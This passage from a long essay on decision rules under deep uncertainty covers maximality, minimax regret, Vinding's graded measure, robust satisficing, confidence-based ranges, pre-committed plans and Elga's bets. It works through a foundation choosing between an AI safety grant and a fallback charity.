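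A modest argument for the midpoint is that no figure in the range is more than 20 units from 10, whereas any other estimate would be more than 20 units from one of the ends. But the midpoint depends entirely on those ends, which are the two figures the staff find hardest to defend. If they had put the bottom of the range at -15 instead of -10, the midpoint would have been 7.5, and the foundation would have chosen the fallback before hearing any argument. The rule also treats the range as a precise estimate of 10, which the staff said they didn't have.

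Under minimax regret, the foundation chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret on a distribution is how far its expected value falls below that of the best available option. If the foundation funds the programme and the most pessimistic distribution is right, its regret compared with the fallback is 8 − (−10) = 18 units. If it chooses the fallback and the most optimistic distribution is right, its regret is 30 − 8 = 22 units.

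Minimax regret is attractive to funders because it counts both missed opportunities and harm as losses. It always agrees with the midpoint rule when the fallback has a fixed value. The two rules can differ when the values of both options vary across distributions, or when there are more than two options.

A third option can change the choice even if nobody would choose it. Suppose the foundation could also pay for a campaign to discredit the programme's line of research, worth 15 units on the gloomiest distribution and -20 on the most hopeful. The programme's largest regret rises from 18 to 25, because the campaign is now the best option on the gloomiest distribution. The fallback's largest regret is still 22, and the campaign's is 50, so the foundation switches to the fallback. It is hard to see why adding a bad proposal should change the choice between two better ones.

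### Vinding's graded measure

Maximality avoids that problem by comparing options in pairs. However, EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) lists at least three entries in the 2026 competition that argue against the rule, of which Vinding's is the most developed.

He objects that maximality ignores almost every update and then responds abruptly to a tiny one. The foundation's programme needs more than 18 extra units to beat the fallback, so adding 18 has no effect on the grant decision, but adding another tenth of a unit changes it. A single distribution that slightly favours the fallback can also block a preference for the programme, even when all the others strongly support it.

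Vinding illustrates the veto with people who face a lifetime of torture. You can do nothing, or take an action whose expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Maximality permits doing nothing. DiGiovanni and Mogensen can point to other moral reasons for acting, but Vinding objects to the claim that concern for good consequences gives no reason to act.

He proposes that one option can be better than another to a degree. If one has the higher expected value on every distribution, the foundation should favour it fully, with a score of 1. Otherwise the degree to which it should favour A over B is

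(midpoint of A − midpoint of B) / (half-width of A + half-width of B)

The half-width (half the distance between the ends of the range) is 20 for the programme and zero for the fallback. The programme starts with a score of (10 − 8) / 20 = 0.10.

| What the staff learn | Programme's range | Score against the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | -10 to +30 | +0.10 |
| It is worth 3 units less | -13 to +27 | -0.05 |
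| It is worth 3 units more | -7 to +33 | +0.25 |
| It can't do harm | 0 to +30 | +0.47 |
| It can do at most 10 units of good | -10 to +10 | -0.80 |
| The stakes are 50% larger | -15 to +45 | +0.23 |
| It is worth between 9 and 20 | 9 to 20 | +1 |

Every argument now changes the score, and arguments that narrow the programme's range of possible values can change it a great deal. An argument that the stakes are higher makes the programme look better, because it raises the top of the range by more than it lowers the bottom. Under maximin, which depends only on the bottom, the same argument would make the programme look worse.

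Vinding suggests using the score to help decide how strongly to back an option and how much to prioritize further research. He doesn't say how much money a funder should give at a score of 0.10. For a yes-or-no grant, only the score's sign matters unless one option is better on every distribution, so the foundation would be using the midpoint rule. Vinding isn't committed to this formula and thinks better graded rules may exist.

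The judges raised three problems. Mogensen wasn't sure what a degree of preference means, since whether to prefer A to B seems to be a yes-or-no question. Clifton objected that consequences common to both options can reverse the verdict. Suppose the foundation's earlier grants, which it can't take back, are worth -20, 0 or +20 on three distributions:

| | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Midpoint |
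|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme | 30 | -10 | -10 | 10 |
| Fallback | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Earlier grants and programme | 10 | -10 | 10 | 0 |
| Earlier grants and fallback | -12 | 8 | 28 | 8 |

The programme has a higher midpoint than the fallback when considered on its own, but a lower one once the staff count the earlier grants, even though the difference between the two options on each distribution stays the same. Vinding replies that the comparison concerns total outcomes, so a change in the background may be relevant. He adds that such reversals happen only where maximality gives no ranking.

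Clifton would instead use the midpoint of the differences, which the earlier grants can't affect. But that rule's rankings can form a cycle. For example, grant A might be worth 9, 9 and 4 on the three distributions, and grant B 6, 11 and 6, with a fallback worth 8 on each. A's advantage over B is 3, -2 and -2, with a midpoint of 0.5, so A ranks above B. B's advantage over the fallback is -2, 3 and -2, also with a midpoint of 0.5, so B ranks above the fallback. But A's advantage over the fallback is 1, 1 and -4, with a midpoint of -1.5, so the fallback ranks above A.

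The most serious objection for the foundation is that the ends of the range are themselves vague. Clifton thinks they are "hopelessly fuzzy", and DiGiovanni sees no reason to think the upper end is either closer to zero or further from it than the lower end is. Vinding answers that vague ends produce a vague score, which leaves a much smaller range of cases undecided than maximality does.

How much smaller depends on how vague the ends of the range are. If the bottom of the programme's range could be anywhere from -20 to -5 and the top anywhere from 20 to 40, the score could be anywhere from -0.40 to +0.42. The 3-unit argument lowers it to between -0.55 and +0.29. As Vinding says, the argument has had an effect, but the staff still can't tell which option the score favours. His rule helps them only if they can estimate the ends more precisely.

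### Good enough in many futures

A different response is to decide what outcome would be good enough, then look for the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances, rather than look for the best option. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) call this robust satisficing.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) examines the version that grew out of Robust Decision Making, a method from the RAND research institute. Analysts run a computer model thousands of times with different assumptions and look for policies that do acceptably in most runs. In one application, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and the two together. They measured each policy's regret across 1,611 combinations of parameters, chosen to represent all plausible futures, and then varied the five parameters that mattered most.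 Combining the two policies could do better than the tax alone if people had varied preferences and either the technologies offered increasing returns to scale or people learned about them by using them.

Seeing which futures an option fails in can help a funder think of a better one. BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* gives the example of flood defence, where a first round of analysis may lead planners to a new arrangement of walls. Similarly, the foundation might find that its programme backfires mainly when the grantee publishes everything, and change the terms of the grant.

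As a rule for choosing, though, robust satisficing depends heavily on what counts as good enough. Suppose the staff measure robustness by the share of the range in which an option is satisfactory:

| Good enough means | Before the argument | After the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Worth at least 5 units | Programme 62.5%, fallback 100% | Programme 55%, fallback 100% |
| Worth at least 10 units | Programme 50%, fallback 0% | Programme 42.5%, fallback 0% |
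| Regret of at most 10 units | Programme 80%, fallback 70% | Programme 72.5%, fallback 77.5% |

With a standard of 5 units, the foundation chooses the fallback both before and after the colleague's argument, and with 10 it chooses the programme both times. The argument changes the choice only under the regret standard. If the programme's range is 9 to 20, the 5-unit standard doesn't favour either option, because both always meet it.

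These percentages also illustrate a worry that Mogensen and Thorstad discuss. Measuring shares of the range treats every part of it as equally important, which looks a lot like giving each part the same probability. If the staff could justify those probabilities, they wouldn't have been deeply uncertain. Mogensen and Thorstad think the worry may have an answer. They also compare robust satisficing with approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. An option gets one vote for each possible future in which it does well enough, and the option with the most votes wins. But there is no agreed way to count possible futures, as there is for voters.

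### When higher stakes widen the range

A commenter raised a similar objection to Vinding, arguing that if the evidence can't rank the distributions in a set, none of them is an outlier and the midpoint has no special status. Vinding answered that the set's boundary is blurred, which suggests that some distributions are more plausible than others.

The confidence approach, developed by the decision theorist Brian Hill, represents beliefs with a series of nested sets of probabilities, whereas the Bayesian view that Hill (2019) examines gives each event a single probability. For example, you might accept with little confidence that a contestant has a 42% chance of winning a competition, and with more confidence that the chance is between 30% and 50%. You can't be less confident in the range, because it includes the 42% estimate. Under this approach, decisions with higher stakes require more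 confidence, and therefore a wider set.

*Making confident decisions with model ensembles* (Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, 2021) applies this to hurricane insurance. One leading modelling firm combines 13 models into a weighted average, though some of them are built on incompatible theories of the Atlantic climate. The average hides how far the models disagree. The weights depend on how well each model reproduces the past, but the main record for hurricanes hitting the American coast has only about 300 storms, roughly a third of them major. Insurers who distrust the average sometimes multiply it by a factor above 1, which managers choose without any principle. AI safety grants meet none of the conditions that Roussos and colleagues conclude are necessary for a reliable average: small uncertainty, plenty of data, and similar results from different ways of scoring the models.

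The foundation's staff could agree on three ranges for the programme's value per $1 million, then use maximality within whichever range suits the stakes.

| Size of grant | Range before | Range after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 9 to 10.5 | 6 to 7.5 | Programme, then fallback |
| $100,000 | 3 to 18 | 0 to 15 | Either, both times |
| $1 million | -10 to +30 | -13 to +27 | Either, both times |

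The 3-unit argument determines whether the smallest grant is made and doesn't affect the others. That seems a sensible way to treat a modest argument. It also answers part of Vinding's complaint, because a far-fetched distribution that is only in the widest set can't rule out a small grant.

The staff still have to decide how much confidence each level of stakes requires, and they could manipulate the result by splitting up grants. Before hearing the argument, a foundation that made a hundred separate grants of $10,000 would choose the programme every time, while one that considered the same $1 million as a single grant would find the options incomparable. To prevent this, a foundation would need to set the stakes by the total sum a policy is likely to move. It would also need a rule for choosing within each set, since the confidence approach determines only how wide the set should be. *Confidence,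 consensus and aggregation* (Hill, 2026) extends the approach to combining the beliefs of several experts, and keeps that step separate from the decision.

### What to ask before adopting a rule

A funder who picks a decision rule after hearing an argument can usually justify what it already wanted to do, because each rule has some merit. The main question is therefore whether the staff can state the rule beforehand. Suppose the foundation has been using the midpoint rule, and the argument lowers the programme's midpoint to 7. A director who favours the programme could switch to maximality, which still permits it, or raise the weight on the best case from 0.50 to 0.55, which gives the programme a score of 9. Neither change is unreasonable on its own, but a funder who makes either one after hearing the argument is no longer following a rule.

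A full statement of a decision rule includes its inputs. Minimax regret needs a list of the options under consideration, and robust satisficing needs a standard for good enough. The confidence approach needs a schedule that sets the range for each level of stakes. For the midpoint and graded rules, the staff should write down both ends of the range and the reasons for them, because moving either end by a few units can affect the result as much as the argument does. If the staff can't agree on the ends to within 10 or 15 units, they shouldn't use a rule whose result depends on a difference of 2.

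Rules that permit both options also need a tie-breaker, such as continuing existing grants, and the foundation should choose it before it hears the argument. Otherwise, staff may remember the argument and let it decide the grant, even though the rule permits either option.

The staff can test a rule by reversing the argument and asking whether they would still follow the rule if the colleague had said 3 units more instead of 3 units less. Under the midpoint rule, the foundation would keep the programme if the colleague said 3 units more and end it if the colleague said 3 units less. If the foundation is willing to do only one of these, it should look for a different rule.

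## Following arguments by a plan fixed in advance

The test of reversing an argument treats two possible responses as parts of one policy. The policy can have a justification that neither response has by itself, so a foundation with a wide range can make some use of the colleague's 3 units.

In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue that asking which way of deciding performs best gives people little guidance, because the tests either pass a very wide range of methods or measure something other than what people ultimately care about. A commenter whom other readers call Lukas replied with an example about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

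Suppose a friend plans to give $1,000 to AI safety research next week. He will give $2,000 if you say it's a good idea and nothing if you say it's a bad one. You have no idea whether these donations do more good than harm. If you looked into it, you think you would be equally likely to find a slight consideration in favour or a slight one against. Either would leave you as clueless as before, so it couldn't justify saying "good" or "bad". But you could decide now to say "good" if the consideration is favourable and "bad" if it isn't. Your friend would still give $1,000 on average. The plan only moves $1,000 from the case where you find a point against the research to the case where you find one in favour, and Lukas suggests that this might be better than giving no advice.

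### What the plan gains

In the running case, let v be the programme's value minus the fallback's, which is anywhere from -18 to +22 depending on the distribution. The colleague will report next week, and the report is equally likely to raise v by 3 or lower it by 3. The foundation decides now to fund the programme if the report is favourable and the fallback if it isn't.

Half the time, the programme gets the money and does v + 3 units more good than the fallback would have done. The other half of the time, the fallback gets the money and the difference is zero. The plan is therefore worth

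0.5 × (v + 3) + 0.5 × 0 = (v + 3) / 2

Suppose the foundation ignores the report and tosses a coin instead. It funds the programme after a favourable report a quarter of the time and after an unfavourable one another quarter of the time:

0.25 × (v + 3) + 0.25 × (v − 3) + 0.5 × 0 = v / 2

Subtracting one from the other cancels the doubtful quantity, v, so the plan is better than the coin by 1.5 units on every distribution in the set.

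| Policy | Worth, compared with always choosing the fallback | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Always fund the fallback | 0 | 0 |
| Always fund the programme | v | -18 to +22 |
| Toss a coin | v / 2 | -9 to +11 |
| Fund the programme only after a favourable report | (v + 3) / 2 | -7.5 to +12.5 |
| Fund the programme only after an unfavourable report | (v − 3) / 2 | -10.5 to +9.5 |

Few foundations choose by coin toss, but many split their money between causes they can't rank. If half the money does half the good, giving half of the $1 million to each option is worth v / 2, the same as the coin toss. The plan therefore beats an even split by the same 1.5 units, so under maximality the split is no longer permissible once the plan is available.

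The plan doesn't beat always funding the programme on every distribution, nor does it beat always choosing the fallback on every distribution. Its advantage over always funding the programme is (3 − v) / 2, which runs from +10.5 on the gloomiest distribution to −9.5 on the most hopeful. The foundation therefore still can't tell from the 3 units whether AI safety or health does more good, but it can conclude that if it is going to support the programme some of the time, it should do so when the news is good.

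Your friend's donation works the same way, except that it varies between nothing and double the usual sum. With $1 million in place of $1,000, the gain over giving no advice is 3 units. The gain shrinks if returns diminish. It falls to 1 unit if the second $1 million does 4 units less good than the first, and to zero if it does 6 units less.

### More than one argument

Suppose n independent arguments arrive before the foundation has to decide, and each is equally likely to add or subtract 3 units. (Arguments that share a source are not independent, so a funder has to discount them.) Let S be the running total of these changes. The programme's advantage per $1 million is then v + S.

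A funder with a flexible budget could spend a base sum of b million dollars, plus k million for every unit of S. Compared with leaving the money in the fallback, that is worth

(b + kS) × (v + S) = bv + (b + kv)S + kS²

S averages zero, so the middle term does too. S² averages 9n, because each of the n arguments contributes 3² and the arguments are independent. The average total is therefore bv + 9kn. A flat grant of b million is worth bv, so adjusting the grant in response to the arguments gains 9kn units on average, whatever v is.

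If the funder starts from a base of $2 million and adds or subtracts $50,000 for each unit, ten arguments could move spending to between $0.5 million and $3.5 million. The gain over a flat grant is 0.05 × 90 = 4.5 units. The flat grant is worth between -36 and +44, so the plan makes a small, secure improvement to a gamble the funder still can't assess.

For a single $1 million grant, varying the amount in proportion to S gains less than giving all or nothing depending on whether S is positive or negative. After four arguments, S lies between -12 and +12. A funder who raises the grant steadily from nothing at -12 to $1 million at +12 gains 1.5 units over an even split. A funder who gives the full amount when S is positive, nothing when it is negative and half when it is zero gains 2.25 units. Proportional spending makes more sense for a large funder whose extra dollars do less and less good.

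On any one distribution, the best policy is to fund the programme when v + S is above zero, so the threshold for the running total S is −v. A funder certain that v was −18 would wait until S passed +18, and one certain that v was +22 would keep funding until S fell below −22. Each threshold between −22 and +18 is best on some distribution in the set, so maximality permits all of them, and the foundation has to pick one.

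Refusing to respond to arguments becomes harder to defend when more of them are expected. If seven are on the way, there is a 1 in 128 chance that all of them will be favourable. Together they would add 21 units, making the programme better than the fallback even on the most pessimistic distribution. Funding the programme only in that case is therefore better on every distribution than never funding it, by at least 3/128 of a unit. With eight arguments on the way, always funding the programme is also worse on every distribution than another policy. These margins are tiny, but they support Lukas's remark in the thread under *Winning isn't enough* that it is much harder to show that every plan is permissible than that every action is.

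### When the distributions disagree about the arguments

So far, every distribution has given a favourable report the same chance. Call that chance p. No distribution can expect the report to raise its own estimate on average, so if a favourable report adds 3 units, an unfavourable one has to subtract 3p / (1 − p). That comes to 2 units when p is 0.4 and 4.5 units when p is 0.6. The plan is now worth p(v + 3) and the coin is still worth v / 2, so the gain is

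3p + (p − 0.5)v

When v is +22, the plan beats the coin only if p is above 0.44, and when v is -18, only if p is below 0.60. If one of the foundation's distributions has p at 0.4 and v at +22, the plan does one unit worse than the coin on that distribution. The problem is that the plan now changes how much money the programme gets on average as well as when it gets it, and nobody knows whether the programme should get more or less.

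The result still holds when p is not 50%, as long as all the distributions agree on p. If favourable reports have a 70% chance, the fair comparison is with a lottery that funds the programme 70% of the time, and the plan beats that lottery by 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 units. The result fails if the distributions disagree about p, because then no fixed lottery matches the plan's average spending under every distribution. Lukas recognised this when another reader raised it.

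The tolerance also shrinks as doubt about the programme grows. Allowing for the health charity's long-run effects widened the range of v to between -33 and +37, which means p has to stay between about 0.46 and 0.55. Funders who are less sure whether safety work helps therefore need a more precise estimate of how often they will hear good news about it. Counting past arguments doesn't help much, since it would take about 150 of them to estimate p to within 8 percentage points.

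The foundation can avoid this problem by fixing the total first. Suppose it commits $1 million to exactly one of two similar safety programmes, with a report due on each, and chooses whichever gets the better report, tossing a coin if they tie. The two reports differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and when they do, choosing the better one gains half the gap between them over choosing at random. The expected gain is 3p units, which is positive for every v and every p above zero. The drawback is that the reports no longer influence how much goes to AI safety as a whole.

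### Whether the shift really is common to all distributions

The derivation also assumes that a favourable report raises the programme's value on every distribution, though not necessarily by the same amount. If a favourable report adds 1 unit on some distributions and 7 on others, and an unfavourable one subtracts the same, the plan gains between 0.5 and 3.5 units over the coin. But if a favourable report lowers the value on even one distribution, the plan does worse than the coin on that distribution and so no longer counts as better.

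Evidence that AI is more dangerous than expected fails this test when the programme might backfire, because higher stakes then widen the range instead of shifting it. Suppose the report is equally likely to raise the stakes by 50% or lower them by 50%. Compared with the coin, funding the programme only when the stakes turn out high gains 7.5 units on the most hopeful distribution but loses 2.5 on the gloomiest. A committee that plans to give more whenever AI looks more alarming may well be right, but this argument doesn't support its plan.

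Even the free software case is less certain than it looked. One reply to Lukas pointed out that putting more effort into a project has many effects besides the one the consideration was about. The plan is clearly better only if the good news is good news about all of those effects together, which the reply called an especially high bar. DiGiovanni's advocate for digital minds faces the same difficulty, since what she discovers may be evidence about considerations she hasn't discovered yet. On some probability distributions, an encouraging report could mean that the staff have been looking where encouraging results are easiest to find.

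Lukas had already conceded something close to this. The plan works for people who have many considerations on each side and can't weigh them up, but not for people who can't tell whether a given consideration counts for or against. That distinction is probably right, and it means the plan offers least to funders who fully accept the unawareness argument. Those funders can still check whether each argument is evidence about the long-run future. An accounting error that understated the programme's budget by a tenth hardly is, but a new theory of how AI developers respond to safety research may well be.

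Another difficulty raised in the same reply is that research takes time that would have gone to something else. Doing research and then following it may be better than doing it and ignoring it, but neither is obviously comparable with doing no research. A later commenter tried to remove the problem by imagining a finished report that takes five seconds to look up and whose side effects plausibly cancel out. The problem is less pressing for a foundation, since colleagues will bring it arguments whether or not it asks for them.

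### Two bets and a sure $5

An older debate is about whether someone with a range of probabilities can choose sensibly over time. Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that perfectly rational people never have such ranges. He imagines a person who knows she is about to get two offers in quick succession, both concerning the same proposition, such as that it will rain tomorrow.

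| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

Taking both bets guarantees $5, so it makes no sense to reject both. Suppose, though, that she gives rain a probability range of 10% to 80%. The expected value of bet A then runs from +$12.50 to -$5, and that of bet B from -$7.50 to +$10. Under maximality she may turn down each bet as it is offered, and under maximin she must, so under either rule she can end up rejecting both. Isaac Levi, a leading defender of sets of probabilities, accepted that a rational person may do this. Elga finds that absurd but admits he has no further argument for anyone who disagrees.

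The foundation can make the same mistake with grants. Suppose the programme applies for $1 million in January and again in June, and the colleague's reports are favourable in January and unfavourable in June. Maximality permits the foundation to decline the first application and accept the second. If it does so, it gets v − 3, when accepting the first and declining the second would have given it v + 3. It is 6 units worse off on every distribution, even though its rule permits both choices.

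Philosophers use the term money pump for a series of trades, each acceptable to the person making it, that leaves her worse off than when she started. A foundation committed to the programme with the free software could switch to the fallback and later to the programme without the software, losing 3 units, because its range permits both switches. Extreme caution doesn't protect it either. A comment under *Why Not Subagents* describes a "myopic veto rule", on which an agent turns down any trade that looks worse by even one of its measures of value. A committee that changes course only when every member agrees behaves much like this. If it starts with the programme without the software and can add the software only by first switching to the fallback, some member will block that switch and the committee will stay with the worse version. The commenter grants that this rule leads to bad sequences,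 but objects that it is only one of the rules available to an agent with incomplete preferences.

Elga considers having the person follow the midpoint of her range, so that she would never reject both bets, but he thinks this defeats the purpose of having a range. He describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. If the evidence about the next object is too thin to support a probability of exactly 45% for toothpaste, it is also too thin to make a ticket that pays $100 for toothpaste worth exactly $45. He also considers having her narrow her range whenever she acts, so that turning down bet A would make her more confident of rain. She would then be changing her mind about the weather because of which bets she took.

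Her remaining option is to plan to accept bet B when she turns down bet A, and then keep to that plan. Elga objects with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, she has turned down bet A and is now offered bet B. In another, she is offered only bet B. Bet B has the same possible payoffs in both situations, and her beliefs about rain are the same, so he argues that rationality can't require her to accept it in the first and leave her free to reject it in the second. If breaking a plan doesn't bother her, he thinks "Don't break plans!" has no more authority than "Don't break mirrors!" He raises the same objection to judging whole sequences of actions as rational or irrational.

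In 2014 the philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele replied that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong, and that without them a person with a range of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Wlodek Rabinowicz has made the related point that money pumps and similar traps work only on people who decide each question separately instead of deciding them all together. A person who considers both of Elga's bets at the start has four policies to choose from, and she can rule out "reject both" without knowing anything about rain.

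That answers the charge that she must end up with nothing, but it doesn't explain why she should still care about her policy once bet A is no longer available. Sally's case is hard because it removes every ordinary reason for keeping to a plan. Foundations have several such reasons. For example, their grantees rely on published criteria when they hire people. Foundations also make many similar decisions, so habitually ignoring the plan would harm them repeatedly.

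### Better as a whole, but in no single case

Elga's bets produce a visible $5, but the plan for following the colleague's report never produces a visible gain over its opposite, which funds the programme only after bad news. If the report is favourable, the plan funds the programme and the opposite funds the fallback. If the report is unfavourable, they swap. The two results are incomparable either way, so the foundation could never point to what the plan did and show that it was better. Yet the plan as a whole is better than its opposite by 3 units on every distribution.

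*Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) discusses a puzzle with this structure. Suppose you can't rank two prizes, and adding a dollar to either one wouldn't make you prefer it, so your preferences are "insensitive to mild sweetening". Someone tosses a coin to decide which prize goes in the left-hand box and which in the right, then adds a dollar to the left-hand box. That box gives you the same chance of each prize as the other, plus a dollar, so it seems you should take it. But if you could see inside the boxes, you wouldn't prefer the left-hand one, however the coin had landed. Hare advises taking the box with the extra dollar.

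According to *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024), a person who refuses the dollar can appeal to the principle that one gamble isn't better than another if there is no state of the world in which it gives a result at least as good, but this principle conflicts with stochastic dominance. Stochastic dominance, which is among the most widely accepted principles in decision theory, says that a gamble is better if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some. Ralf Bader's *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) defends using it even when some outcomes are incomparable, and Rabinowicz also sides with Hare.

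In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody finds a further problem with judging case by case. He considers the principle that you shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse. He argues that any plausible theory for people with incomplete preferences that obeys this principle will sometimes have them prefer X to Y and Y to Z without preferring X to Z, which exposes them to money pumps.

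Hare's prizes are hard to compare because of the chooser's values. The foundation's problem is somewhat easier because the difficulty comes from its beliefs. Under each of its probability distributions, the plan and the alternatives have ordinary expected values, and the plan's is always higher than the coin's. A foundation that insists on judging case by case would have to tell its grantees that the plan is not better, even though it is better on every reasonable view of the evidence.

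Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, a later version of the same paper, take the puzzle further and conclude that many forms of incomparability can't exist. Suppose that two lives, an artist's and a banker's, are incomparable, and that a coin toss will decide the lives of two people:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | first an artist, second a banker | first a banker, second an artist |
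| Lottery 2 | both slightly better-off artists | both bankers |

Each person has an even chance of each career in both lotteries, but the artist's life is slightly better in the second. The second lottery therefore gives both people better prospects and seems better overall. But if the two lives are incomparable, two artists are not better than an artist and a banker, even with the slight improvement, and neither are two bankers. So no possible outcome of the second lottery is better than any possible outcome of the first. Tarsney and colleagues think that one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is better than one of the other's, a principle they call Negative Dominance. Anyone who accepts this principle, and also accepts that better prospects for everyone make a lottery better, has a reason to give up incomparability.

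A foundation with a set of distributions can avoid this problem. Suppose the artist's life is worth x on one complete ranking, the banker's is worth y, and the improvement is worth 1. The first lottery is worth x + y whichever way the coin lands. The second is worth 2(x + 1) on heads and 2y on tails, which averages x + y + 1. So the second lottery is better by 1 on every such ranking, even though its outcomes are incomparable with those of the first. Anyone who takes incomparability to mean disagreement among complete rankings should therefore reject Negative Dominance, and in *Share the Sugar* Tarsney and colleagues agree that this is the most natural reply. Lederman also shows that when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough domain, keeping Negative Dominance requires giving up Independence, the standard axiom that mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change which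 is preferable.

The foundation's plan doesn't depend on how this dispute ends. Funding the programme after good news is better on every distribution than funding it after bad news. The plan can lead to the first, and tossing a coin can lead to either. So one possible outcome of the plan is better than one possible outcome of the coin toss, as Negative Dominance requires.

### Choosing afresh or carrying out a plan

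Clifton and DiGiovanni mention a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, which applies maximality to whole plans. A person works out which plans her set of distributions permits and then picks one, perhaps using a second rule such as minimax regret. Following that plan protects her from sure losses like the one in Elga's example.

A reader asked what happens to someone who picks a new plan from the permissible ones at every step. The reply in the thread was that she would probably make an inconsistent series of choices. To avoid this, she must also rule out any currently permissible option that would complete a plan that was worse from her earlier point of view.

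Funding the programme and declining it are both permissible in January, and again in June. A foundation that decides afresh in June can decline in January and then fund the programme after bad news, because it ignores its earlier decision. A foundation that judges the two decisions together sees that this was a bad plan from the start, and rules it out.

David Gauthier and Edward McClennen used the term "resolute choosers" for people who keep to a plan because they made it. Resolute choice is controversial mainly because it can require people to do what they would now prefer not to do. A plan for following arguments is much less demanding. As long as the threshold lies between -22 and +18, the plan never conflicts with a clear verdict. If the running total lifts the whole range above the fallback, the total has passed every permissible threshold, so the foundation funds the programme. If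 the running total pushes the whole range below the fallback, the foundation funds the fallback. In every other case the foundation finds the options incomparable, so following the plan doesn't require it to choose an option it considers worse.

Brian Hedden's time-slice view of rationality implies that a plan may not bind the person who made it. It treats a person today and the same person next year as separate decision-makers, and the later one need not follow the earlier one's intentions. Clifton and DiGiovanni note that the earlier one should still constrain the later one's choices if she can. This separation is almost literal for a foundation, since its June committee may have different members from its January committee. The January committee can bind its successors through bylaws or a signed grant agreement.

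A threshold also makes a foundation behave as though it had a precise estimate. If it funds the programme whenever the running total is above zero, it acts as a funder would if it initially thought the programme and the fallback were equally good. Lukas took this as a reason to think that the foundation must consider that estimate reasonable, perhaps among others. He asked what beliefs could justify changing one's actions a great deal in response to new details about how people slaughter shrimp, but not at all in response to news about the long-run future. One reply was that the estimate that fits the foundation's behaviour is only a mathematical device. A person might consider only probabilities from 0.2 to 0.49 and from 0.51 to 0.7 reasonable, and still be free to bet as if the probability were 0.5.

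In practice, both sides would have a foundation choose a threshold and stick to it. Elga allows that the same evidence may permit several precise probabilities, so on his view two foundations with the same evidence could reasonably use different thresholds. On the other view, the evidence permits a range of thresholds and each foundation picks one. The two sides still disagree about whether the threshold expresses a belief.

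### A funder that made no plan

Most funders hear the argument before they make a plan. Here, the colleague has already reported 3 units in the programme's favour, and the foundation wrote down no plan beforehand. It might ask what plan it would have made, but the answer doesn't settle the grant, because always funding the programme, never funding it and following the report were all permissible. The foundation would fund the programme now under the first and third policies but not under the second.

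If nothing else has changed, the foundation can't decline to fund the programme now and then fund it after hearing an argument against it. Declining after good news is consistent only with a policy of declining after bad news too. The staff can check for this inconsistency by reversing the argument, as they would to test a decision rule.

Earlier decisions matter for the same reason. If the foundation funded the programme last year despite an unfavourable report and refuses it this year after a favourable one, the two choices together are 6 units worse than refusing last year and funding this year. Elga would say that last year's money is gone and can't affect what is rational this year. He may be right about what rationality requires, but the foundation's options are incomparable, so it needs some way to choose, and consistency with last year is at least as good a reason as any other it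 has.

The foundation can also adopt a plan today for future arguments. It shouldn't count the 3 units it has just heard towards the opening total, because the staff would then be choosing a threshold already knowing how the next grant would turn out. They could start the total at zero and base this year's grant on something else, such as an existing promise.

A committee can run into another problem if it narrows its options with maximality and then chooses among the survivors on other grounds. Suppose its members like an even split best because it avoids conflict, always funding the programme second best, and the plan least. Maximality removes the split because the plan is better on every distribution. The members then choose always funding the programme, which is incomparable with the split, and never adopt the plan that caused them to drop it. Lukas thought that no rational agent would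 do this. The thread's participants didn't agree on a remedy, but a committee can avoid the problem by ranking the plan above any other option it would accept only as a substitute for the split.

### A rule for a grant committee

A committee could adopt the following rule for a programme that it can't rank against its fallback:

1. For the next five years, we will give $1 million a year either to the programme or to the fallback. The running total starts at zero.
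2. We will ask one person each year to look for the best new argument for the programme, and another to look for the best new argument against it. Both get the same time and budget.
3. Two members who don't know the running total will score each argument in units. They will score it at the bottom of the programme's range, at the top, and at several points in between.
4. If all the scores have the same sign, we will add the one closest to zero to the total. If they don't, we will leave the total alone and use the argument to revise the range.
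5. We will score an argument only for what it adds to those we have already counted.
6. We will fund the programme if the total is above zero and the fallback if it is below. If it is exactly zero, we will repeat last year's choice. In the first year, that means the fallback.
7. If a revised range lies entirely on one side of the fallback, we will follow the range.
8. Changes to this rule apply only to arguments that we receive after making them.

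The second clause is meant to keep good and bad news about equally likely, although no committee can be sure it has succeeded. A committee that expects its sources to lean heavily in one direction should fix the number of grants beforehand and use the scores to choose which programmes get them.

Suppose the arguments that count add 3 units in the first year, subtract 3 in the second and subtract 3 more in the third. The only argument in the fourth year is a forecast that AI is more dangerous than people thought, which scores +15 at the top of the range and -5 at the bottom. Arguments in the fifth year add 6 units. The running total is 3, 0, -3, -3, 3. The committee funds the programme for the first two years, the fallback for the next two, and the programme again in the fifth. In the fourth year it also widens the programme's range, but the forecast does not change what it funds.

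## Updating on a series of arguments

If a committee keeps a running total of scores for the arguments it hears, the total will move too far when several arguments repeat one point, or when the person presenting them has left out arguments against their view. A foundation that revises a single best estimate each time a colleague brings a new argument has the same problem.

Probability theory limits what the foundation can expect from a series before it hears any of it. A coherent funder can't expect its credence to rise on average, or to fall. Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up:

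P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

= P(H and E) + P(H and not E) = P(H)

In the first line, the two credences the funder might end up with, each weighted by its probability, average to the funder's current credence. Philosophers call this conservation of expected evidence.

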